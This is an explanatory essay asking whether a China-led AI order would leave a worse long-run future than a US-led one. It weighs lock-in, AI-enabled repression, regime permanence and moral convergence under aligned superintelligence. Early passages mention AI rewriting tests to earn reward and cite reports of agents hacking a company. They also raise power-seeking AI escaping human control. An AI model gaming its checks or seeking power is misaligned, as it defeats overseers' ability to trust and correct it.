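# Would a China-led AI order leave a worse long-run future than a US-led one?

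## What exactly is being compared?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI). A US-led or China-led order would arise if one of them pulled far ahead and used its AI to set the terms on which everyone else lives. Politicians, company heads and researchers have argued about this prospect since 2024, and many in Washington and Silicon Valley assume that a China-led order, under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), would be worse. The comparison here is about long-run value, or how good the whole future would be, rather than the more familiar question of which country is better to live in today. Long-run value includes the lives of people not yet born and, on some views, of digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers.

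### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. An AGI could do the job of a very good chemist, while a superintelligence might find in a week drugs that the whole profession would otherwise need decades to discover. It might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. No such system exists yet. In a 2023 survey cited in the paper, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047, and many forecasts have since moved earlier. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be quick, because each generation of AI can help with the research needed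 to build the next.

Aligned AI reliably pursues the aims its makers intended. This is hard to achieve because developers train a system by rewarding its behaviour, and the reward only approximates what they want. For example, a system rewarded when a computer program passes its tests may learn to rewrite the tests. Under intent alignment, the AI does what its controller wants, whether good or bad. If a police chief asks for the names of everyone likely to join a protest, an intent-aligned system draws up an accurate list. *Alignment to Evil*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an organisation that solves alignment can choose its superintelligence's aims, and may choose ones that suit only itself. It therefore matters who controls an AI even if it is aligned.

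A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, illustrates the idea in *The Free World Must Prevail* with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. An American-led coalition with technology some 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The war killed 292 people on the coalition side and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a state with nuclear weapons.

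Lock-in means that nobody can change a regime or a set of values any longer. Dictatorships have so far depended on people who might refuse an order. In November 1989, East German border guards opened the Berlin Wall to the crowds instead of shooting at them. Aschenbrenner imagines robot soldiers and police that obey a single leader perfectly, leaving no opening for a coup or a revolt. An elected government could also cause lock-in if it built its present moral views into every powerful AI system with no way to revise them.

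### When the question arises

The comparison between China and the United States covers only futures in which humans keep control of AI, since any argument about Chinese or American values presupposes that somebody's values steer it. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but that a superintelligence outside human control might end up at the top of that hierarchy itself. It would then hardly matter which country had built it. How likely this is remains disputed, and Rendall and colleagues do not regard loss of control as inevitable. Forty percent of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. As evidence that current systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, Rendall and colleagues cite the August 2026 reports on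 how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

People often confuse the question of which country has better values with the question of which is likelier to build an aligned superintelligence. The answers could differ, since a country with better values could have worse engineering. Jackson Wagner separated the two questions in a reply to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (Tomás B., 2025), a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong ("USG" stands for the US government). Wagner wrote that before asking what a nation's leaders would do with an aligned superintelligence, one has to ask whether that nation's laboratories seem likely to produce one.

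The question also assumes that a state directs the AI. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. If a company won and stayed largely independent of its government, its founder's aims could matter more than its home country. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion expect governments to step in before that happens. One of them, writing as Afterimage, compared the situation to a private company inventing the nuclear bomb, and doubted that any government would let the company decide how to use it.

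Even a government project might not stay under the government's control. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence) gives the example of an American defence agency that develops the first superintelligence, after which the head of the training programme seizes power. The post argues that whoever controls the system could defeat any opposition, so a democracy and a totalitarian state would both end in a de facto global dictatorship unless someone took special steps to prevent it. The comparison would then be between individuals, and we could infer little about them from their nationality.

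The comparison also depends on the size of the lead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) disputes that any lead in AI would be decisive, arguing that development has no finish line and that competitors can replicate each advance. It notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Rendall and colleagues report similar doubts from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and from analysts who expect spies to erase any advantage. The disagreement is mostly about speed. Aschenbrenner expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and on that assumption four years would be ample time to act, which weakens the nuclear example.

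If no decisive lead emerges, two AI powers will coexist and neither will set the terms alone. This affects what officials can choose. Erich Grunewald, another respondent in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, thought that people very rarely face a choice between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. A more realistic choice is between an American AGI that China matches after six to twelve months and one that China matches after three to six. A policy that moves the world from one case to the other may be worth having, but its value is only a fraction of the difference between a US-led and a China-led order.

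### What "China wins" can mean

Even if all these conditions hold, the phrase "China wins the AI race" is ambiguous. Arjun Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* collects warnings from American politicians, investors and AI executives and finds that they shift between separate fears: that China will rule other states, that its political model will spread through wealth and prestige, and that its own regime will become impossible to overthrow. These outcomes would harm the long-run future to very different degrees.

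Conquest has the highest stakes. If China overthrew or controlled other governments, including the American one, nobody would remain outside its order to try another way of living or to help those who resisted. Combined with lock-in, the entire future would then depend on the aims of one group of rulers. Panickssery considers the fear unfounded, mainly because China has little history of intervening far from its borders. A commenter replied that if China had a monopoly on superintelligence and could take over the world while losing and risking almost nothing, it obviously would. Panickssery concedes that a European in 1895 might have dismissed the United States as a distant country with hardly any army, and would soon have regretted it. So the two sides can agree about China's past conduct and still disagree about whether it came from a settled disposition or a lack of means.

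The spread of a political model by prestige is a milder outcome. Many countries have adopted American institutions because America was rich and admired, and a China that AI had made richer could attract imitators in the same way. That would still be a loss, because there would be fewer liberal democracies (states with contested elections and with courts, rights and a free press to limit the government). But imitators can change their minds. Much of Eastern Europe dropped Soviet institutions within a few years once Moscow stopped enforcing them. The danger is that a government that also imported AI surveillance and automated policing might make itself impossible to remove, and its citizens would then be unable to abandon the model even if they stopped admiring it.

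If the Chinese government used AI to entrench itself only at home, other countries would remain free, at least at first. Panickssery takes the fear of such entrenchment from a passage by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, about governments that use AI to repress their own citizens in ways "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow". The people who would lose most are therefore the Chinese, more than a billion of them, and their descendants for as long as the regime lasted. Panickssery's label for the fear, "Protection From Our Conquest", is too narrow because it covers only what he thinks Americans would lose, the chance to topple the Chinese government. How much of the future entrenchment would spoil depends on what share of the world's resources, and perhaps later of those in space, China came to hold.

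All of these outcomes have American counterparts, and a fair comparison would include them. The alternative to Chinese conquest might be American conquest, and the alternative to an entrenched Communist Party might be an entrenched American government. A comparison can easily favor the United States from the start by setting China at its most ambitious against the United States as it ordinarily behaves.

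### Party, state, leader and people

"China" can also mean the CCP, which rules the country; the state, made up of the ministries, courts and armed forces through which the party rules; Xi Jinping, the current leader; or the Chinese people, whose culture is far older than the party. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* (OscarD, 2025) uses Taiwan to distinguish the government from the culture. Taiwan shares the mainland's cultural heritage but has developed democratic institutions, and OscarD judges that it does much better on pluralism and openness to new moral ideas. If that is right, the problems with a China-led order would come from the system of government rather than from Chinese values.

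The American side needs the same care. The constitution, the courts and the federal agencies outlast any president, and Donald Trump's administration is not the American people. In the comments under Tomás B.'s question, JenniferRM defended the United States largely by the ideals and habits of its citizens, and condemned China by the acts of its rulers. Afterimage objected that this compared one country's people with the other country's leaders. JenniferRM had also hoped for an elected world government, and Afterimage thought neither leader was clearly more likely to bring one about. JenniferRM answered that the mismatch was deliberate, because American culture restrains American officials, whereas no election restrains the CCP. That is a good answer in ordinary times, but it is weaker if a government has a superintelligence, because that government may no longer need the cooperation of the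 people whose values were supposed to restrain it.

Leaders and their outlooks also change. A commenter on OscarD's post objected that the analysis assumed the party's values would stay as they are today, although the Chinese leadership's worldview has changed massively more than once over the past century. American presidents leave office after eight years at most. The long-run future depends on who holds power when change stops being possible, and nobody knows whether or when that will happen.

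Finally, about four in five people are neither Chinese nor American. Tomás B., who is one of them, asked in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system. An order could treat its own citizens well and everyone else badly, so a judgment of its long-run value has to count both groups.

### How the debate arose

The current debate dates from 4 June 2024, when Aschenbrenner released the book-length manuscript *Situational Awareness*, as Lawfare reported. Its section *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that the survival of freedom depends on the United States and its allies reaching superintelligence first. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Garrison Lovely (2024), in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI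 Arms Race*, compared the commission's story to the Cold War "missile gap", a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist. Companies also helped shape the debate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling the president that America must win "the AI War".

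Such appeals mostly assumed that an American victory would be better for the world. On 19 April 2025, Tomás B. asked whether anyone had justified this assumption in writing, in a post that drew 87 comments. Some commenters cited American checks and balances, and others cited Chinese redistribution of wealth. Mitchell Porter suggested that the differences between human political systems are almost negligible compared with the power of superintelligence. This was an early form of the argument that the future would be much the same whichever country won. In October 2025, OscarD considered the question and favored the American side, with reservations.

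The exchanges of 2026 have been sharper. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) declared it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as the CCP. A post of 3 June, listed among the follow-ups to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, predicted that China would not win the race and asked whether a Chinese victory would be much worse. Rendall and colleagues have since argued that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". Anthropic and Scale AI have a commercial interest in the story, which is a reason to check their claims about China's intentions, but this leaves open what a Chinese lead would mean.

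The US currently leads in AI, though perhaps not by much. Asia Society put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly two to three months in spring 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. It used the figure to argue that export controls on chips had not preserved America's lead.

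## Would Communist Party dominance end freedom for good?

Many people who warn against a Chinese victory in AI believe that the CCP would rule badly and that nobody could ever remove it. The second belief matters more for long-run value, because a bad government would ruin many lives even if it fell after fifty years, but could spoil the whole future if it never fell. The argument has four steps: AI would free the party from its dependence on human enforcers, the party would use AI to repress people more thoroughly, its power would reach far beyond China, and no one could ever undo the result. One can accept the early steps and still doubt the last, which has the least evidence.

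### What the warnings claim

Aschenbrenner gives the fullest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*. He imagines obedient robot police and AI systems that check every citizen for dissent, with lie detection that almost never fails. All earlier dictatorships ended, and he thinks superintelligence could remove nearly every threat that ended them. He supports freedom and democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants people to be able to experiment, compete and correct their mistakes. On this view, even a well-meaning permanent regime would be a disaster, since it would preserve its founders' errors. The argument therefore applies even if the CCP is not exceptionally cruel, though it counts equally against a permanent American regime.

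Aschenbrenner is less certain about China than his tone suggests. He admits that he does not know the party's intentions and that the party might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

Amodei reached a similar position in two essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and proposed that a coalition of democracies take a clear lead in AI, keep advanced chips from its rivals, and share the benefits with countries that joined it. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. He was gloomier in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he listed the four tools that worried him most: autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, personalised propaganda, and strategic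 advice better than any human's. He ranked the CCP first among those who might misuse them, followed by democracies with strong AI industries.

On 14 May 2026, Anthropic responded to these fears by asking the US government to tighten controls on chips and to stop Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. It thought these measures could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

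Other prominent warnings are much shorter. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in the *Washington Post* on 25 July 2024 that the choice was between democratic and authoritarian AI, and that "There is no third option" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*). He also predicted that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would force foreign companies to hand over user data and would find new ways to spy on their own citizens (extract in OODA Loop, 2024). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made a similar claim in RealClearWorld in September 2025. If America lost, he wrote in *Will AI's Future be American?*, the world would risk "a global order where freedom is eclipsed by state-run surveillance and coercion". On his podcast, *Verdict*, he said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese" (PolitiQuote, *We're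 in a race to win AI*). Neither Altman nor Cruz explained in these statements why a Chinese order could never end.

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and would gain if those laboratories had fewer chips. The Decoder reported that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and mentioned the company's $200 million Pentagon contract. Amodei himself includes AI companies on his list of dangers. Anthropic's policy paper makes a case against a strong and competitive China, but most of the case for permanent tyranny has to come from elsewhere. In the paper's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models still trail American ones by a few months, and China gains ground through quick adoption and cheap exports. Anthropic also rejects the idea that the competition has a finish line after which one side has won conclusively.

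### Soldiers and police who can refuse

Amodei thinks the need for human enforcers has always limited repression, because most people refuse to do certain things to others. Enforcers can also warn the victims or sell their support to a rival, so a ruler has to keep them content, which makes repression expensive. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 90,000 people full time to watch a population of 16 million, and relied on even more informants.

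AI could change this first in surveillance. Governments can already collect more messages and recordings than their officials could ever review. Amodei expects a sufficiently powerful system to make sense of all of it and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never openly said so. Armed drones could then replace many police and soldiers. Amodei's main worry about such weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

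The best evidence that AI already strengthens the party's control comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *AI-tocracy*, found that unrest in an area of China led local governments to buy more facial recognition technology, and that those purchases reduced later unrest. The researchers compared records of unrest with records of government purchases. The unrest data covered 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, and the purchasing data covered nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The buyers included city police departments, and Beraja told Democracy Digest that the technology seemed "effective in chilling unrest".

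Beraja and colleagues also followed the companies that won the contracts. These companies went on to develop more new products, for commercial customers as well as for the government, and became more likely to export. Firms without contracts suffered no detectable harm. In this industry, government spending on repression seems to have funded innovation, contrary to the common hope that dictatorships will fall behind in technology because they stifle inventors.

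The study's list of unrest comes from a database of news events, so some of the fall in protests could be a fall in reporting. More importantly, police can use facial recognition to work out whom to look for, but officers still have to make the arrest. Better cameras made the Chinese police more effective, but the party needed its police just as much as before. *AI-tocracy* is good evidence that AI can help an authoritarian government keep control, but it provides little evidence about whether a government could do without human enforcers, which no state has yet tried.

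With an aligned superintelligence and enough robots, a government probably could end freedom for good. The ruler would still depend on the few people who train the AI, guard it and have access to its instructions. He could watch a hundred engineers far more closely than two million soldiers, but a disloyal engineer would be much more dangerous than a disloyal soldier, because he might be able to seize total control by himself.

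AI might also help the opposition. Amodei pointed out in his 2024 essay that repressive governments survive partly by keeping people from learning how many others share their discontent. He imagined everyone carrying an AI as good at organising peaceful resistance as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia. But he said this would require democracies to have the best AI, so that dictators could not block or censor it. In a China-led order, the party would have the best AI and would decide what people could learn from theirs.

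### Would a secure party still repress?

A government that can repress people without human help may not want to repress them. Aschenbrenner and Amodei assume that it would, and the party's present conduct, especially in Xinjiang, gives them good reason. Beraja and colleagues also found that local officials buy AI when people protest. But the party does these things while it still has something to fear, and if it had superintelligence it might have nothing to fear.

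OscarD replied in October 2025 that a government needs to rule harshly only if it fears losing power. If everybody knew that overthrowing the party was impossible, its leaders could tolerate much criticism and even some protest. Tiny drones could stop anyone who turned to violence, so the police would no longer need to search for people with dangerous opinions before they acted. The government might forbid little more than armed rebellion. OscarD tentatively thought that people under such a government might have somewhat more personal freedom than people in China have today.

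Entrenched authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed, as OscarD conceded, and this is the usual reason given for expecting Communist Party dominance to end freedom for good. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because no regime has ever been free of threats to its power. Even Stalin, at the height of his power, had to worry about generals, colleagues and foreign enemies. So we can't tell from history whether these regimes kept up their repression because they liked it or because they never felt safe enough to stop.

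AI would reduce the party's need to repress, but it would also make repression much easier, and I would put more weight on that. A ruler who mildly dislikes satire might leave it alone if suppressing it meant paying thousands of censors and annoying the public. If suppression had almost no drawbacks, mild dislike would be enough. Governments also forbid things that pose no danger to their rule, so fear of revolution is not their only motive for control. The political writer Richard Hanania observes that China treats surrogacy as a crime in practice, and he attributes this to a general suspicion of whatever seems strange or unnatural. Several democracies ban surrogacy too, so the example is weak evidence about China in particular.

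The freedom that OscarD describes is also worth less if speech cannot change anything. People value free speech partly because they enjoy saying what they think and hearing from others, but it also allows a society to discover that its rulers are wrong and to make them stop. A secure party could let people speak and still prevent them from correcting it. Suppose it decided that digital minds could not suffer, and built trillions of them to do unpleasant work. If that decision was mistaken, philosophers might be free to publish books explaining why, but the work would continue. The party could also withdraw this freedom whenever it liked.

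So a relaxed party would make the future considerably less grim than Aschenbrenner's version. Fewer people would live in fear, and most might be able to choose their friends, work and amusements. But they would still have no say in how they were governed, and society would lose the ability to correct mistakes, which was Aschenbrenner's reason for valuing freedom.

### How far the party's power would reach

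Repression inside China does not by itself threaten freedom elsewhere, but Amodei expects it to spread because of an imbalance of power. If one country's military controlled what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and other countries had nothing similar, he thinks the others would be as helpless as mice at war with humans.

Amodei doubts that threatening to use nuclear weapons would be enough to protect a country. A powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. He also suggests that China might take control of a country without invading it, gradually, through surveillance and propaganda, in which case a nuclear response might never seem justified. Other defences, such as drones to fight drones, would work only for a country with comparable AI. Amodei fears that no such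 country might exist, because the leading country's AI would help to build its next AI and the gap could keep growing.

Hanania, replying to Aschenbrenner, doubted that the Chinese state pursues power single-mindedly enough to do all this, even if it could. He argued that governments often copy their peers even when a calculating strategist would not. When the scientist He Jiankui created the first gene-edited babies, Western ethicists were outraged and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, although some people in the West had predicted that China would use genetic engineering to produce a generation of superior children. Hanania thought China might likewise neglect AI as a weapon unless Americans persuaded it otherwise, so warnings like Aschenbrenner's could help create the danger they described.

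That reply is now partly out of date. By May 2026 Anthropic could cite the Chinese military's purchases of commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. China now treats AI as a military technology, regardless of where it got the idea. However, nearly every country with a large military does the same, and buying drone software falls far short of planning to rule the world.

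The party's methods could also spread through trade. Anthropic argues that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats in other countries suppress dissent, which is consistent with the finding that contracted firms export more. A foreign government that buys Chinese cameras still makes its own decisions, though, and may later lose an election or a civil war. Beijing would have much more influence over that government if the country's whole economy ran on Chinese models in Chinese-built data centres. Such a relationship would be closer to an unequal alliance, which can end, than to conquest.

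Amodei also argues that if no country wins outright, the world might split into autocratic blocs, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each government too strong for its own people to overthrow and none strong enough to defeat the others. This is a fair reason to worry about AI-enabled repression even without world conquest. But each bloc would still have rivals, and rivals have done a lot to bring down authoritarian regimes.

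### How regimes have ended

War, resistance and failed successions have brought down most totalitarian states, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. Splits among the rulers and the example of freer countries have often helped. Whether AI could make a regime permanent depends on whether it could protect it from all of these threats at once.

The death of a leader is the hardest event for a dictatorship to avoid. Mao died on 9 September 1976. Within a month his successors had arrested his closest allies, the Gang of Four, and within a few years they had abandoned most of his economic policy. *The totalitarian threat*, by the economist Bryan Caplan (2008), focuses on succession in explaining how long such regimes last. In an extract posted at Econlib (2005), Caplan argued that a totalitarian state falls dangerously far behind freer rivals if it shuts its future leaders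 off from the outside world, but if it lets them learn from that world, what they learn tends to weaken their faith in the system. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, rose through the Soviet party and then, once he led it, relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections.

Caplan concluded that the greatest technological danger was anything that solved the problem of succession, and the greatest political danger was a move towards world government. A regime that ruled everywhere would have no rivals to keep up with and could teach its heirs whatever it liked. In a later Econlib post (2008), he recalled putting the chance at 5% that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He admitted that this figure involved a lot of guesswork, and it covers every possible government, so it is not a forecast about China. His reasoning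 does suggest that a decisive victory by anyone would remove an important safeguard, the presence of rivals.

AI could help with succession by extending the leader's life by decades, testing every candidate for loyalty, or even making human successors unnecessary. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of aims unchanged. Human institutions drift because each generation teaches the next imperfectly. A digital system can store many identical copies of its aims, compare them, and repair any copy that differs. They concluded that an institution run by such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Their claim is about technical feasibility, and it assumes an institution strong enough to defeat any outside threat.

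Popular revolt would probably stop working once machines had replaced the police and the army. In Romania in December 1989, crowds had already filled the streets, but Nicolae Ceaușescu fell when the army changed sides. A robot army that obeyed only him would not have done so. Regimes can also fall to foreign armies, as Nazi Germany did in 1945 and the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia in 1979. They can also come under pressure when their people see a better example abroad, as many East Germans did on West German television. Both threats depend on countries outside the regime's control, so they would disappear if China dominated the world but survive, at least in part, in a world of rival blocs.

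Splits within the leadership are harder to assess. AI surveillance would make it very difficult to plot, and conspirators would have few soldiers to recruit. But someone has to decide whom the AI obeys. The CCP has about 100 million members, and its senior leaders have fought each other bitterly before. If the AI obeyed "the party", it would need a rule for deciding what the party wanted when two factions disagreed, and each faction would want to write that rule. Aschenbrenner avoids this problem by putting one man in charge, but the party itself would then have no more power than anyone else.

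Even if a single ruler controlled a perfectly obedient AI, the system might not be permanent. The AI would keep him secure, but it would also carry out any reforms that he or his successors chose. Had the Soviet Union possessed a loyal robot army in 1985, Gorbachev would have inherited it and could have used it to protect his reforms from the hardliners who tried to overthrow him in 1991. For the system to last forever, a ruler would have to instruct the AI to enforce certain rules against all future leaders, including himself. Some rulers might want this, especially old ones who distrusted their heirs. Others would be reluctant to give up the power they had just won. The warnings mostly leave out this choice, although their claim of permanence depends on it.

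### How small the risk of collapse would have to be

Permanence is also a demanding claim because even a small risk of collapse adds up over time. Suppose a regime has a 1% chance of collapsing each year. Its chance of surviving *n* years is then 0.99ⁿ. That gives it about an even chance of lasting 69 years, as long as the Soviet Union did, and less than a 1% chance of lasting 459.

Even if the risk of collapse were only 1% per century, the regime would almost certainly be gone in 46,000 years. That is a very long time for anyone living under it, but short compared with the future that people who worry about lock-in have in mind. To have even odds of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse below about one in 1.4 million. The same arithmetic applies to American democracy and every other institution that people hope to keep.

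This calculation assumes the risk stays constant, but it might fall. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first century and then halves every century, because the regime keeps improving its defences and no rival remains to catch up. The risks then add up to 2% over all time, so the regime has about a 98% chance of lasting for ever. Past dictatorships never managed this, partly because each change of leader brought a new danger of collapse. The techniques that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe are alarming because they could stop that danger from recurring.

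Nobody knows which of these patterns would apply. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that some route to collapse stays open, with a 1% risk of collapse per century, and a 10% chance that AI closes every route completely. After 100,000 years the regime would still have about a 10% chance of being in power, nearly all of it from the second possibility. The fall of every past dictatorship therefore doesn't settle the matter, because a small chance of complete closure accounts for almost all of the long-run danger. Aschenbrenner's argument also needs more than the claim that AI makes dictators safer, since even a dictatorship a hundred times more stable than the Soviet Union would eventually end.

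Communist Party dominance could do lasting damage even if it eventually ended. A government that controlled the world for five centuries could destroy languages and religions that nobody could revive, decide what kinds of digital minds to create, and claim resources in space before anyone else could reach them. Its collapse might also lead to another dictatorship with the same machines.

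## Would aligned AI lead either winner to much the same future?

Even a permanent victory would matter less if China and the US would use it in roughly the same way. On this "similarity view", a China-led and a US-led future would be about equally good, provided that the AI is aligned. Some people hold this view because they think humans have enough in common to want the same things once they know more and have had time to think. Others expect superintelligence to change the world so much that today's ideologies stop mattering, or point out that the CCP's outlook has changed before and could change again.

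The first of these arguments relies on reflection, in which people revise their values as they learn more, hear arguments and think things over. Moral convergence occurs when reflection leads people with different starting values to agree.

### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is the best-known plan for building an AI around reflection. It proposes that the first superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, rather than what anyone currently asks for.

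He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him the box he asked for wouldn't give him what he wants. Fred's "volition" is what he would choose if he knew the facts. The AI would extrapolate it further, working out what Fred would want if he also thought more clearly and had the character he wishes he had. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but tells himself it's because Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. An AI that acted on his extrapolated volition would not help with the murder.

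The AI would make the same calculation for everyone alive, account for how people would influence one another, and act where the results agreed. A person's extrapolated wishes might be unpredictable ("spread"), contradict each other ("muddle"), or be too remote from their present views for them to understand ("distance"). The AI should then be much slower to make something happen than to prevent it. If our distant future selves would adore cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that may be a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to read, the AI would shut down.

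Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting procedure, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better. He called the essay obsolete before he had finished it. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the plan: it would be extremely hard to carry out, and human values may not converge.

He also considered builders whose ideology he detested. Asked what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, he answered that they would probably botch it like everyone else, and cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an instead of tiny smiley faces. But if they were skilled enough to succeed and humble enough to fear their own mistakes, they might ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. The American would refuse to obey the Qur'an. He would listen only to advice that the programmers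 were willing to follow themselves, such as to distrust his present opinions, work out what he would think if he were wiser, and include the whole of humanity. The programmers could accept this without giving up their faith, since they would expect a wiser humanity to become Muslim.

The same reasoning could apply to a devoted Chinese communist and a devoted American liberal. Each believes his ideas are true, so each should expect humanity to accept them after enough honest thought, and neither needs to fix the outcome in advance. Yudkowsky wanted to give people no motive to fight over who built the AI. But he excluded projects whose leaders simply wanted to rule the world or whose members never worried about being wrong, and he admitted he did not know whether even the remaining projects would find something to fight over.

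The plan could also go wrong. If only a fifth of humanity cared about being kind, the rest might vote to let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", who would either approve the predicted outcome or have the AI switched off. But the result would then depend partly on the judge's politics. A judge from Beijing might reject any future in which the Communist Party had disappeared, and one from Washington might reject any future without elections or private property.

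### Whose wishes count

Apart from such a veto, the builder's nationality hardly matters in this plan, because the AI consults everyone. There are about four times as many Chinese people as Americans, so, other things being equal, Chinese people would have about four times as much influence on the result, whichever country built the AI.

A government that had just won a race for superintelligence might not want to give foreigners most of the say. If the AI extrapolated only its own nation's wishes, the Chinese and American versions would start from different populations and might produce different futures. An AI that extrapolated only the leader's wishes would depend even more on who built it. An obsession that would make little difference among a billion people could shape the result if the AI consulted only the person who had it. The leader would also miss what Yudkowsky called growing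 up "farther together", since people become kinder partly through each other's influence.

A ruler whose AI simply obeys him need not reflect on his orders. The AI might warn him that he would regret an order, but he could tell it to be quiet and carry the order out. Yudkowsky thinks that giving a man a genie that will grant a fatal wish once he tells it to stop arguing is little better than shooting him.

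Yet a government is most likely to ask for obedience. A commenter called sanyer, in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, thought an AI was much more likely to serve whoever controlled it than a whole country or all of humanity. Under *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, another commenter argued that presidents and party leaders alike rise to the top because they seek power, so it would be naive to expect either to give up a means of keeping it. If both used obedient AI to stay in power, the two futures would again be similar, but for a much bleaker reason than Yudkowsky's. The hopeful version requires a ruler to ask the AI to correct his wishes even though he could have whatever he wants.

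### A world no ideology was written for

Porter argued in the LessWrong thread that nobody wrote the *Communist Manifesto* or the *Federalist Papers* with superintelligence in mind. He borrowed the term "out of distribution" from machine learning, where it describes a case unlike anything in a system's training data. An AI that tried to follow either text would have to reinterpret that text's main ideas. Marx's working class sells its labour to the owners of factories, but no such class would exist if machines did all the work. "One person, one vote" would make little sense if a digital citizen could copy himself a million times before an election.

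Porter found it hard to infer anything about a superintelligence from the political system that produced it, but he did not conclude that the results would be the same. He suspected that accidents of culture and individual psychology might matter more than the system. He suggested asking existing AI models how they would apply such doctrines if they were nearly omnipotent. He also looked for clues in each country's favourite science fiction. His Western example was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AIs look after a rich and free society, and his Chinese example was Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* series, in which civilisations destroy one another out of fear.

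The two futures could differ even if we can't predict either one. When you throw two dice, you have no reason to bet on one to roll higher, but they will usually show different numbers. Porter's argument is a reason to be less sure which country would do better, but not to think that little depends on which one leads.

Some parts of an ideology would also survive the change better than others. Marx's account of factory wages would be obsolete, but the rule that the party leads everything could apply to a galaxy as easily as to a province. The American principle that governments need the consent of the governed could survive too, though someone would have to decide which digital minds were entitled to give it. Rules about who makes decisions are likely to matter more in the long run than any particular economic policy, and the two systems disagree about those rules.

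Vladimir Nesov made a claim in the same thread that sounds like Porter's. He thought the outcome would be a random draw from nearly the same range of possibilities whoever set off the leap to superintelligence, because the science of alignment is poor and nobody is willing to wait for it to improve. In that case neither government would get the AI it intended. His argument therefore supports indifference about who wins only if alignment fails, while the similarity view assumes that it succeeds.

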